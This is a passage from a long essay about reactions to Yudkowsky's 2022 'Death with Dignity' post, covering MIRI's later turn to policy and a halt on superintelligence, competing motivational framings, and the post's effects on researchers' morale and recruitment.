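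Bensinger replied by quoting Yudkowsky's "I don't know" from the November discussion, then gave his own recommendations:

- Think more clearly, and keep norms of open and honest communication.
- Help people in machine learning and academic science to understand the situation.
- Understand and resolve the major disagreements about AI risk.
- Try to solve alignment, especially with new approaches. He thought the biggest obstacle was that people can't read what current systems are doing, so he favored better ways to understand them or methods that produce more readable ones.
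- Work out in advance which miracles are fairly plausible, what evidence would reveal one, and how to use it.
- Build skilled teams that could exploit a miracle, for example by helping Redwood Research become excellent at running machine-learning experiments.

He also suggested recruiting physicists for a fresh perspective and encouraged people to attempt alignment themselves even if they expected to fail.

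This answers the question, and the advice about interpretability and Redwood was specific enough to act on. But it came from Bensinger, who said that Yudkowsky might disagree with him that alignment was the most likely place for good surprises. Nearly everything on the list is also research or preparation for research. The only outsiders he wanted to reach were scientists, and he recommended nothing involving governments or the general public.

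Bensinger agreed that MIRI was overdue for a post collecting its main strategic conclusions and hoped to publish one in the "not-distant future"; it appeared 21 months later.

### The strategy MIRI chose

MIRI published no newsletters between July 2022 and April 2024. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) described a "major shift in focus" that MIRI had set out in a strategy update that January. MIRI's top priority was now broad public communication and policy change. Malo Bourgon had become chief executive and Soares had become president, and MIRI was hiring communications staff and starting a technical AI governance team.

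In the January update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI's first goal was to raise the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. If the political will for a halt was missing, MIRI would push for an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Public communication was meant to support the policy work. Research continued, but MIRI expected it to matter less than policy or communication.

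Bourgon explains that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also become somewhat more hopeful about persuasion. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and non-specialists reacted more sensibly than MIRI had predicted. Leading scientists and the heads of the biggest AI companies then signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

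The update is the best evidence that Bensinger's last verdict was right. MIRI became a little more hopeful when the facts seemed to change. Bourgon described the situation as slightly less bleak than a year earlier, and wrote that policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. MIRI also didn't require agreement. The update itself included one person's objection to the whole choice of strategy. That person argued that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that persuading laboratories and scientific advisers would achieve more than hoping for major regulation within three years.

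### Whether the post pointed toward it

The January update contains much of the April post's thinking without the word "dignity". Bourgon wrote that it would be a mistake to give up or to pile up optimistic assumptions and live mentally in a world that isn't real. He expected any breakthrough to come from an unexpected direction and to favor people who had stayed in touch with reality. He also quoted Yudkowsky's November 2021 statement about hoping and preparing for a miracle, but cut the sentence off just before the part about dying with more dignity.

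The longer-term plan also shows some continuity. In the comments on the April post, Yudkowsky had supported work on making people more intelligent, although he doubted there was time for it. According to the update, he and Soares now thought humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of ability, but should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. A long halt would provide time for this.

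But the post also pointed away from a campaign for a halt. In Yudkowsky's story about DeepMind, the main problem is that nobody can tell the managers how to build a safe system, even if they listen. The new strategy also needs governments to coordinate in a way he had thought out of reach in November 2021. It avoids the problem in the story because managers can stop building a system without knowing how to make it safe, as long as their rivals have to stop too.

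The post goes a long way toward explaining why MIRI stopped putting research first, but not why MIRI turned to governments. Bourgon's reasons for that were events of 2023, after the post was written. He wrote that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement.

The title of the 2022 post still caused some trouble. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the 2024 update, one commenter welcomed a "merely pessimistic" strategy, in contrast to the "fake" one of 2022. The commenter later apologized for the tone, but thought MIRI should know that many people distrusted its public statements. Someone replied that the 2022 post had been "needlessly confusing" rather than dishonest.

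### The book and the work since

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The book is as bleak about the technical problem as the April 2022 post. But the post forecast that humanity would fail, whereas the book's prediction depends on somebody building superintelligence, which readers can try to prevent.

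MIRI's staff took the same approach in *The Problem*, a shorter introduction published that August (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. They also gave a "current view of MIRI's research scientists" that smarter-than-human AI would be an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrived this decade. In 2022, Bensinger had taken care to show that MIRI's researchers didn't share one estimate. The two statements are compatible, because a person can expect disaster if AI arrives soon and still give humanity fair odds overall, but MIRI was now much readier to present a shared view.

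The condition matters when interpreting Soares's estimates. He told *The Times* that the risk of extinction was "at least 95%" if current trends continued, according to PanARMENIAN.Net's *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). In an interview published in October 2026, he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). He hasn't necessarily become more optimistic, since the lower figure covers only a decade and allows for governments changing course. He also said he didn't think extinction was inevitable.

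At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, aiming for $6 million. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. Its researchers had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, and now wanted to turn it into specific legislative steps, such as ways to monitor advanced chips. Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI still funded "a small amount" of technical alignment research. It reported that members of the US Congress had called the book valuable, but said it was too early to judge its effect.

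MIRI's communications team grew from five people to thirteen in 2026, according to 4o4-ai's *MIRI Newsletter 125*, a third-party summary. Yudkowsky and Soares also briefed Senator Bernie Sanders. In June, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for AI news and analysis, which MIRI calls an experiment, and reported that the governance team would present six papers at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. In October, MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements of willingness to cooperate on AI governance.

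That memo fits the deal Soares wants. He told the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), that the United States and China should treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought an agreement between those two countries alone could stop any company or third country from reaching superintelligence. He added that countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis.

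### Before and after 2022

In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant said the main difference was that MIRI had become much less willing to play along with AI companies and effective altruists, and much more willing to criticize them openly. This matches what MIRI did. In November 2021 Yudkowsky discussed whether DeepMind or Anthropic might host his projects, and four years later he asked governments to stop both companies from building their main product.

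The commenter Benquo thought the post should have led to an open investigation of what had gone wrong, "not just a pivot". In his view, the movement Yudkowsky had popularized had mainly produced OpenAI, which Yudkowsky considered a catastrophe, and a profession of alignment researchers he mostly didn't trust. If MIRI had cooperated with the wrong people for years, Benquo wanted to know why that had once seemed sensible. Another participant assumed that MIRI had asked itself this in private, and thought its results mattered more than sharing its reasoning. A third suggested that MIRI's failure was partly excusable, since it had taken on a great scientific problem with a deadline it didn't control.

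Another participant in the discussion took the post as real news about MIRI. They concluded that MIRI was no longer working on a plan to solve the problem, lost faith in it, and decided they would have to take responsibility themselves. Bensinger had said it was obviously false that MIRI had given up, but this reader's conclusion was narrower and, in April 2022, close to the truth, since MIRI was still looking for a plan.

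When donors asked about MIRI's record during its 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave a personal assessment. The employee considered the early mathematical research and the book clear successes, and thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee concluded that projects need an owner with a clear and ambitious vision and that smaller, clearer projects work out more often, but conceded that this might not be much use to a donor.

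## Dignity as a motive, and the alternatives proposed

Yudkowsky's case for the dignity mindset depends on the claim that most people can't keep working hard for something they don't expect to get. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, and thinks it almost certainly won't, will tend to lose heart or start overestimating the odds. To avoid both, he tells readers not to invest their emotions in survival and to aim instead for a slightly better chance of it, which they can achieve. He adds that a person who wins one point of dignity for humanity dies with a hundred of their own.

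Suppose a project has an 80% chance of producing a tool that would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.12%. Someone who works on it to save the world has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of doing so. Someone who does the same work for dignity has an 80% chance of gaining about a quarter of a bit, and so can expect to succeed.

Ruby (2025), in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, remembers Yudkowsky claiming on social media that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. If so, a researcher who says that humanity has a 3% chance may be able to work only because they intuitively believe the chance is much higher. That researcher could honestly give a plan to earn a point of dignity a 70% chance of success, but not a plan to save the world. No data supports the 70% figure. The three researchers in the planning exercise fit the pattern,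 since each gave about 70% to whatever assumption their plan needed, but they are only three people.

In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a midwinter gathering called Secular Solstice, Speyer says he thinks a low but real chance can feel like no chance at all, though how low it must be varies from person to person. He compares this to a computer that multiplies many small probabilities, gets a number too small to store, and rounds it to zero. Programmers avoid the error by working with logarithms. On this view, dignity similarly keeps a small chance from feeling like none. Speyer offered the idea to his audience only as an option and said he didn't know how far he endorsed it.

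### The first question

Most of this is not clear from the phrase "dying with dignity." When Ladish searched for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives.

Yudkowsky expected some readers to think dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, and he addresses this in the first question of his post. He calls the idea ridiculous because giving up wouldn't increase the odds of survival. He also sees nothing dignified in hiding any regret he feels about the death of his planet.

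Yudkowsky defends easing off after the years when survival looked about 50% likely. He deliberately wore himself out in those years, knowing he couldn't keep it up forever, and he doesn't regret it. He thinks he has already earned a lot of dignity and can be a little kind to himself. He still tells readers that whoever fights slightly longer dies with slightly more dignity, as long as they don't delude themselves about the likely result.

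His point about exhaustion is sensible. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website ClearerThinking, made a similar one in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He argued that working as hard as possible is a naive way to get the most done, because people who refuse to accept their limits undermine the goals they care about.

### Changing the goal or changing the belief

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short defence on LessWrong, explains why Yudkowsky would try to change people's goals. It starts by noting that people who see no good chance of success often do nothing, even when some action would still help. An alignment researcher, for example, might lie in bed depressed, or take a job at a big technology company and spend the salary on pleasure.

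The essay says people should, if they can, change their psychology so that long odds don't stop them, but that the record suggests this is very hard. Otherwise they can change their beliefs, by persuading themselves that something they do will make survival likely, or change their goals, as Yudkowsky proposes. The essay argues that changing beliefs does more damage than changing goals, because beliefs are connected. A person who adopts one false belief will use it to reach others, and will make poor predictions and silly decisions.

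This argument is good. Someone who puts survival at 30% when the evidence supports 0.1% will probably also trust a company's safety plan too much and worry too little about how soon AGI will arrive. Making log odds of survival the goal, instead of survival itself, causes errors too, such as preferring a safe plan to a gamble with a better overall chance. But a person who has changed only their goal still knows the real probabilities and can check a decision against them, which a person who has changed their beliefs can't do.

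In the comments, somebody linked to a video of Connor Leahy, who runs the alignment company Conjecture, giving his interpretation of the post. A reply mostly agreed with him and pointed out that soldiers in a hopeless battle decide to fight until their last breath, rather than deciding that a miracle will save them. Another commenter wanted to add a warning against rash acts, since nobody can work out all the consequences of an extreme plan. The essay had left that out, and its goal alone doesn't rule out such acts.

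### Whether dignity means giving up

AI_WAIFU, a commenter on the April post, argued that aiming to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, whatever the odds or the best course of action. AI_WAIFU doubted that a person with that goal would fight as hard, and didn't want to look back on having adopted it if people did survive. The commenter thought brains need something worth spending effort on. AI_WAIFU's was "a catgirl volcano lair", a joking name for an extravagantly good future.

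AI_WAIFU also cited Yudkowsky's hero in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and didn't want to hear about realism from the man who had created him. Another commenter wanted to be the Harry who builds a rocket to escape from prison. Somebody objected that characters are a poor guide to life because authors design them to be entertaining. The reply was that Yudkowsky had designed Harry as an example of how a rational hero behaves, so readers could fairly treat him as an argument. Harry does show what Yudkowsky admired, but the rocket's success in a story isn't evidence that such a plan would work in reality.

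AI_WAIFU is motivated by the size of the prize, even if the chance of winning it is tiny. Speyer objects that promising a wonderful future on tiny odds works like Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a mugger with no evidence says that something incredibly bad will happen unless you hand over five dollars. However little you believe him, he can make the threat bad enough to outweigh your doubts. Speyer adds that with forced optimism, people might lose their commitment to truth and their last chance to enjoy themselves.

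The objection is weak at the odds under discussion. Speyer himself says a seat belt is worth wearing on a short drive, when the chance of a serious crash is about one in a hundred million. Yudkowsky put the chance of survival below 0.1%, but 0.1% is a hundred thousand times the crash risk, so the chance of survival could be far lower than 0.1% and still be worth caring about. AI_WAIFU's plan was to think carefully about the next move, play some stirring music and get to work, which didn't require anyone to believe in better odds.

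Vaniver replied with the comparison to a man who wants to build a time machine and with a military one. He read the post as showing people where the battle line is, so that they don't send bombers over miles of air defences and wonder why they never hit anything. He accepted that some people would lose interest in the war once they saw the map, but thought it made no sense to lie to keep up morale in an intellectual war. AI_WAIFU could agree with all of this, since people who know the true situation can still be motivated by the prospect of a volcano lair.

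One commenter suggested keeping the forecast and the log odds but replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post. They expected this to have a better effect on readers, because people with accurate beliefs do better with a positive attitude than with a negative one. They gave no evidence for this, but it is plausible. They conceded that the new word might convey Yudkowsky's mood less accurately.

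"Heroism" encourages the behavior Yudkowsky was trying to prevent, because heroes take desperate risks. Films often portray bank robberies as heroic, but few people would call a bank robbery dignified. Another commenter thought "dignity" was a good choice for this reason, given how much of the post warns against unethical acts.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish got his alternative from a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. Rose mentioned advice from the card game *Magic: The Gathering* that players who are far behind should work out which cards could still win them the game, called their outs, and play as if one of those cards were coming. Such players are often tempted to limit their losses instead, but this usually just means losing more slowly.

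Suppose you are playing a card game and your opponent will win next turn. Two of the 40 cards left in your deck would win you the game, but only if you attack now and leave yourself defenceless. Attacking gives you a 5% chance of winning, while defending guarantees a loss with a more respectable final score.

Ladish thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. To him, "playing to your outs" focused on playing rather than dying, and the dignity in "dying with dignity" didn't count for much next to the death. He also wanted to keep hope. Imagining a wonderful future helped him get up in the morning, and he had stopped letting his mood follow the odds. He called this detaching the "grim-o-meter", a phrase from Soares.

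Joe Collman replied that the comparison fails because card players know what is in their deck, while people working on alignment don't know all their outs and may be wrong about the ones they think they have. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of will feel sensible while destroying others they never noticed. He suggested that anyone adopting the phrase should first imagine a person screaming at them that they will never know all their outs, until they feel the truth of it. He guessed that Yudkowsky had chosen "dignity" because it suggests caution.

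Another commenter suggested that one of your outs might be that the next few turns are less devastating than you fear, in which case you would do better to make generally good moves than to stake everything on a particular card. This is Yudkowsky's argument against planning for one improbable world, and Ladish had anticipated it. He told readers without any outs to search for some instead of settling for the closest thing they had. But he thought it was legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts probably wouldn't come together. When pressed, he said he didn't know of any outs himself. He was working on things that outs might require, which is also what Yudkowsky means by preparing for a miracle.

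Yudkowsky's phrase may therefore describe Ladish's work better than Ladish's own phrase does. A commenter defending dignity argued that people often can't tell which of two plans is more likely to prevent extinction, because both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero. They may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified. The commenter compared this to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are. Choosing the more dignified plan helps only if dignity means acting sanely and showing that you care about surviving. If it means not making a fuss, people would choose the wrong plans.

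Ladish was more worried that Yudkowsky's phrase would discourage people from making plans at all, because he thought the shortage of people looking for good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. Collman agreed that discouragement was a danger, but pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. If one reckless plan does as much harm as fifty good ones do good, a slogan has to inspire more than fifty good plans for each reckless one to do more good than harm. Collman expected Ladish's essay to have a good effect on the large majority of readers, but thought it wouldn't take many exceptions to outweigh that.

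Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive plans are usually bad at carrying them out, and mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example isn't very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people despite going badly by the cult's own standards. Even an attack that failed completely would damage the reputation of everyone else working on AI risk, which was one of Yudkowsky's main worries.

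Even when you have correctly identified your best out, playing to your outs ignores how painful or expensive it is to pursue. This doesn't matter in a card game, where any win is better than any loss. In life, a painful or expensive measure might be worth taking if it raised the chance of survival by two percentage points but not if it raised it by 0.02 percentage points, and playing to your outs tells you to take it either way. Yudkowsky's definition of dignity has the same flaw because it counts only survival, but the ordinary meaning of "dignity" provides some of the restraint that the definition lacks, while "outs" does not.

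One commenter doubted that Ladish's advice would work for a crowd, expecting that among a hundred people with no shared leadership, each playing to their own outs, many would work at cross-purposes. Another commenter preferred dignity because it leads people to face the prospect of death early. Humanity's last chances might come shortly before disaster, this commenter argued, and a researcher who had already faced that prospect would be less likely to panic when clear thinking mattered most.

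Perhaps the best compromise came from a commenter who liked both essays. They had gone through a period of mourning in October 2017 and thought it was important, but didn't want to do their daily work in that mood. They suggested that people first absorb Yudkowsky's warnings, then think in terms of outs from day to day.

### Whether dignity is only trying to try

A longer essay on LessWrong accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed, but still objects to dignity points as a motive. The writer asks you to imagine that your mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault and that you are not a burglar. You could look for dignified plans, which would work if the door happened to be badly installed, and try not to hope that it will open. Or you could look for a way to get her out, while remembering that you will probably fail. The writer thinks the second approach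 is more likely to find even the dignified plans.

The essay draws on a warning Yudkowsky himself had given years before, against *trying to try*. A person who only wants to try to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and be satisfied. Someone who only wants to maximize their chances with the resources available can easily convince themselves that their first idea has done it. The writer thought this old advice was healthier than the new, but wasn't accusing Yudkowsky of inconsistency.

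*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* also compares dignity to trying to try, and counts this in dignity's favor because it distorts a person's plans less than a false belief would. Other readers would reject the comparison. One commenter insisted that people earn dignity only by making survival more likely, not by making attempts. By that standard, the lottery ticket earns almost no dignity, because it adds almost nothing to the odds.

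The commenter is right about the definition, but the essay is probably right about how people would use it. Nobody can measure humanity's log odds directly, so people would have to score themselves, and it is easier to believe that you have helped slightly than that you have opened a vault. Yudkowsky's answer to the first question shows how this can happen. He has good reasons to rest, but one of the reasons he gives is that he has already earned a lot of dignity, and by his own definition, the bits he earned years ago don't make the next one worth any less.

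The essay's practical advice is close to Yudkowsky's. It recommends listing the possible miracles by probability, working out what exploiting each would take, and training researchers in the skills required, even if nobody yet sees a promising line of research. It also proposes large cash prizes to reward good ideas for institutions that could help. The reasoning is that many different goals share the same best early steps, which are to gather resources and become stronger, so a good plan for a probably doomed world looks much like a good plan for a hopeful one.

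The writer also separates feelings from beliefs, arguing that you can feel strong and put all your effort into the problem without believing that the future will be good. This amounts to changing your psychology, which the short defence called ideal but very hard. The writer admits that most people's minds might not work this way.

### Different framings for different people

Bensinger said he loved both AI_WAIFU's comment and Yudkowsky's post. He thought each guarded against a different failure, since people who reject the language of dying can lose sight of reality and people who adopt it can lose motivation. He told readers to try several framings and keep whichever worked, because they knew themselves best. He expected the dignity framing to help perhaps a minority of people working on existential risk, "but not a tiny minority", and didn't recommend it to everyone.

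This is the most reasonable position in the debate, partly because the evidence is almost entirely people's descriptions of their own minds. Nobody seems to have compared how much or how well people worked under each framing. The position also reduces Yudkowsky's proposal to one technique among several.

One defender argued that everyone should try the mindset for an hour or two, since people who found it harmful wouldn't keep using it. But readers can give up the word "dignity" more easily than they can give up the post's forecast.

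### Living with a high estimate

By December 2022 the phrase was familiar enough for a Solstice speaker to use it. In *Dying Outside Part 2*, the speaker hated the framing and officially agreed with Christiano and others that humanity's chances were quite good, but admitted that the phrase "does have a way of clearing the mind". The speaker then discussed Hal Finney, a programmer who had written on LessWrong about having a paralyzing terminal disease. Finney kept writing software as his body failed, which doesn't fit the peaceful resignation that Ladish associated with the phrase. An August 2026 essay on whether AGI would arrive too soon for genetic technology to help still linked to Ladish's alternative.

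Ruby wrote a first guide to coping on 13 April 2022, after Yudkowsky's post and the announcements of two powerful AI systems, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. It advised people to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and avoid acting rashly. By 2025 Ruby had become a parent and no longer thought this advice was a complete answer.

The *Slow Guide* separates what people feel from what they believe. Ruby thinks people can tolerate almost any emotion and that fighting grief or fear makes it worse. Ruby approves of people changing how they feel by changing the world or making their beliefs more accurate, but not by adopting a comforting falsehood or never thinking about the danger. The guide advises people to keep enjoying meals, music and their families while they grieve. Ruby also wants to be able to use any unexpected luck, and calls this "creating space for miracles".

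Ruby warns, as Yudkowsky's post does not, that a person can drift toward certainty of doom because it is easier to bear than uncertainty. People often prefer a certain bad outcome to an uncertain one that is less bad, and someone who already expects the worst is less hurt by bad news. Depression also makes predictions gloomier. Yudkowsky guards carefully against false hope, but his "0%" could lead a tired reader into the opposite mistake. Ruby guessed that humanity had perhaps a 3% or 5% chance, then told a commenter that the risk was maybe 90–95% but felt like a certainty.

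Another commenter thought that Ruby's resolve to keep looking at the danger resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals to enforce a belief. As an exercise, the commenter suggested spending a few minutes privately arguing that the risk was close to zero. Ruby had already acknowledged that they would probably look at the danger too much and suffer somewhat for it, but thought that most people looked far too little.

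Greenberg told Rodriguez that the right response to the possibility of extinction is acceptance, meaning that people should stop rebelling mentally against reality so that they can act. His example is a patient with a probably terminal illness who accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by "dignity". Greenberg thinks anyone who isn't certain of doom has room for hope, and he points out that earlier generations faced the threats of Nazi conquest and nuclear war. The comparison is more useful against fear than against Yudkowsky's forecast, because people in 1940 knew roughly what it would take to defeat Germany, while Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to align a powerful AI.

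## Whether the post discouraged researchers

Greenberg's patient already knows the diagnosis, but some readers of the April post were hearing Yudkowsky's for the first time, and critics worried about how it would affect them. A reader might feel miserable for a few days and then go back to work, decide to stay out of alignment altogether, or keep working but stay quiet about any idea that Yudkowsky would probably call hopeless.

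### Distress

The post upset people. The critic who thought it mean-spirited to blur sarcasm and sincerity had heard from three people who lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about it. The commenter Kenny found the post perfectly clear and still expected it to ruin the day, so clearer writing wouldn't have prevented all of the distress.

Another reader said the post had brought them to tears, and wanted somebody to write guidance on living with the idea that humanity is doomed. This reader guessed that it badly hurt 10% to 40% of the people researching AI risk, but admitted to knowing little about how researchers felt. The reader argued that helping those who were hurt would improve humanity's chances, because they would get more done.

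Somebody had pointed out that you can face reality without making yourself feel terrible. A third reader replied that they could not turn the feeling off and were going out drinking. The answer was that, in that case, their best option was to face the facts and feel terrible, but that they should not drink until the end of the world, for the reasons in Yudkowsky's first answer.

Portia, a commenter who belonged to the climate protest group Scientist Rebellion, thought people working on AI could learn from climate activists. Despair had left some activists unable to function, and the group came to see this as one of the main threats to its work. It set up training and task forces, and asked members which activities they found rewarding enough to keep doing for another ten years. Portia gave no figures but said this was working, and that the group hadn't needed optimism to find the kind of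 hope that makes people act.

Some readers found the post comforting. One felt calmer and was glad somebody was being frank. Another sent it to their elderly father, who had no idea why anyone worried about AGI. He replied that no one gets out alive and that they should pray, which somehow helped.

A lost day is less than half a percent of a researcher's working year. Months of depression would mean far more lost work, but most of these comments describe a first reaction and don't show how long it lasted.

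### Leaving the field, or never joining it

The reader who felt calmer wondered whether the post had really demotivated anybody. Mawrak replied that it had, writing that people like solving problems and nobody wants to work on dying with dignity. Mawrak thought someone doomed to fail might as well give up and enjoy themselves. But Mawrak didn't accept that failure was certain, and said elsewhere in the comments that researchers were doing important work.

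Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, gave a similar answer. She said she wouldn't sacrifice a large part of her present life for an astronomically small improvement in humanity's chances, and that she might have given up alignment research altogether if she had shared Yudkowsky's apparent estimate of the chance of success. She put it at about 30%, so she had no reason to stop.

Some commenters predicted that the post would harm others. One loathed it, partly for the effect it would have on alignment researchers, and didn't want to work for the approval of imaginary observers after everyone was dead. Another expected it to strongly demotivate some readers but still thought Yudkowsky was right to publish it. These predictions are reasonable, but neither commenter reported that anyone had left the field.

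The clearest report came from joraine, a final-year computer science student at MIT. Joraine and two friends were about to start master's degrees there, and all three had seriously considered working on AI. Until that day, joraine had leaned toward AI over a well-paid career in distributed systems or cryptography, which would have provided money to give away. The post persuaded joraine and one of the friends not to work on AI or alignment. Joraine reasoned that trying was hopeless if Yudkowsky was right, so their only hope was that he was wrong and the field was "somewhat ridiculous or easily solved".

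The first person to reply, almost certainly Christiano, said this didn't follow, because many people in the field thought Yudkowsky was wildly overconfident, including most of the largest group with real experience of AI. To conclude that the field was ridiculous because Yudkowsky was wrong, joraine had to treat him as speaking for everyone who worked on the problem. Christiano added that assuming the problem away was an extreme case of what the post warned against. Joraine had in effect reasoned like Yudkowsky's imaginary reader with the clever scheme.

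Bensinger agreed and pointed out that a low chance of success isn't the same as no chance. He advised joraine to form their own view of the risk and to work on alignment only if it seemed more valuable than whatever they would do instead.

Joraine then explained that they had wanted to help people live longer since childhood, and had turned to AI because it might solve the problem faster than biologists could. Joraine had started to worry about safety because people like Yudkowsky, who knew more about AI, kept bringing it up. Yudkowsky's authority was therefore a reason joraine became interested in alignment as well as a reason joraine left. Someone who had worked through the arguments independently would have had less reason to leave when one person sounded hopeless.

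Joraine may not have left AI either. In the same exchange, joraine was still choosing between a cryptocurrency startup and a master's degree in AI, and asked which kind of startup would make more money. Christiano guessed that AI was generally the better-paid career. If joraine acted on that guess, the post would have moved a capable student from AI safety to work on making AI more powerful, which Yudkowsky strongly opposed.

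Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, didn't want people who cared about the world to go into AI without a plan for making it safer, and guessed that it would be worth paying some of them to stay out. By his reasoning, joraine's choice of cryptocurrency over AI would have been a good outcome.

The commenter Not Relevant thought it was a shame to lose those the post discouraged, since several lines of alignment research needed capable people. He also saw why Yudkowsky's case for carrying on might fail with newcomers. Raising humanity's chances of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is a strong reason to work on alignment for someone who cares enormously about the distant future, but someone who doesn't may reasonably refuse to spend what they believe are their last ten years in a stressful job for that. Not Relevant thought such people needed to hear that the odds might be better.

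The harm from losing a researcher depends heavily on who is right about humanity's odds of survival. Suppose a researcher would have added a hundredth of a bit to the log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, losing that researcher lowers it by about 0.0007 percentage points. If the chance is 30%, the loss lowers it by about 0.15 points, roughly 210 times as much. Yudkowsky's forecast therefore does the most damage if it is wrong and people believe it.

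### Keeping ideas back

Some people may stay interested in alignment but stop trusting their own ideas. Richard Kennaway commented on the April post that if he had an idea that could pass his "shoulder Eliezer test", the judgment of an imaginary Yudkowsky on his shoulder, he would be working on it. He had none, so he was tending his garden. He declined another commenter's suggestion of a course on AI safety, saying he shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of much existing work. Yudkowsky had expressed that opinion in dialogues published before the post, so the post may not have changed anything for Kennaway.

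The complaint came up more forcefully in June, after *AGI Ruin*. A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment mentioned privately writing a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, much of which matched one Christiano had just published. Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept it private. He worried that people had been afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did, and said anyone who thought they had a solution should speak up.

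A commenter told Yudkowsky that he had a blind spot about his own position. The commenter argued that people stop proposing plans when a highly respected person writes a long, angry post calling everyone else's attempts useless. Whatever he meant, most readers would conclude that they "should just shut up" even if they thought they had a solution. Yudkowsky replied that it seemed inconsistent to feel that way and still write a list of disagreements with him. He suspected that anyone who held back such a list was also afraid of other people's reactions.

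The student's own explanation partly supports both of them. In order of importance, the student's reasons were:

- Turning private notes into a proper post would take a lot of effort.
- People might treat it as the ramblings of a self-important newcomer, which could hurt the student's career.
- Somebody better known would probably write a better reply, as Christiano did.
- Posting caused general anxiety.
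- The student was angry with Yudkowsky and worried that it would show.

The student attributed perhaps 1% of the hesitation to a sixth reason. The student was planning a course on decision theory and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture, which would be awkward after calling his essay dumb. Fear mattered, but the main reason was that writing is a lot of work.

Almost all of this was about *AGI Ruin*. One commenter, however, said that LessWrong had become noticeably more hostile since "Death With Dignity" in April, and that Yudkowsky was partly responsible. The commenter, a non-specialist, had damaged their mental health by thinking about his view of the future. They had decided never to post their questions and criticisms on the site because they expected a harsh answer, if not from Yudkowsky, then from someone who had learned from his example.

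Other participants disagreed about how much Yudkowsky's manner mattered. One said they check whether his claims are true and ignore what he might think of the person checking. Another said they would rather have him judge their plans than anyone else, because he plainly wasn't trying to look professional or impressive. A third objected that people do care about their standing, whether or not they should, and that those who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to meet a higher standard to be heard.

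Someone also passed on advice from a book about avoiding disasters. The book says that leaders who want to hear about problems should admit their own mistakes and arrange regular conversations, so that junior people don't have to take the initiative. Yudkowsky had invited people to talk, but the book warns that an invitation is often not enough.

If people keep good objections to Yudkowsky's forecast to themselves, readers will think it is better supported than it is. That could do more harm than distress or a few lost recruits. The April post didn't silence everyone, though, since many people attacked it in the comments.

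### The people it brought in

Early in the comments, a reader said that seeing the post get so many votes made them feel they were going crazy. They didn't think the post would make them happier or more productive, and asked people who had voted for it to explain why. A commenter called P. replied that the post had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do, so they should try to solve alignment themselves. Christiano's diamond puzzle had also influenced P., who couldn't see how Christiano's organization planned to use a solution. Aditya had decided for the same reason not to leave the problem to experts, and added that Yudkowsky "is not a god". Another reader had decided to "somewhat radically" change the direction of their life.

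These readers had assumed that competent people were dealing with the problem, and the post contradicted that assumption. An admission of failure can draw such people into the work. This one may have been more effective because it came from MIRI, the organization many of them had been counting on.

Chris Leong encouraged at least five commenters, including P. and Kennaway, to get involved, suggesting that they take courses, get careers advice or organize local groups. He asked one volunteer to name ways an AI safety conference could make things worse. Leong thought it was a good sign that the volunteer named seven, including a press scandal and a bus crash that kills several researchers.

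The results in the thread were modest. P. planned to spend four days on alignment that month and expected it to remain a hobby, because P. lived in Europe and knew of no suitable organizations there. A newcomer too young for some programs applied for a high school fellowship that another commenter had recommended. The comments don't show what these people did afterwards.

A later commenter wouldn't have been surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 had done so mainly because of the post. The commenter had occasionally talked with newcomers, who typically said that they hadn't realized how dire things looked or that they had thought MIRI was handling it.

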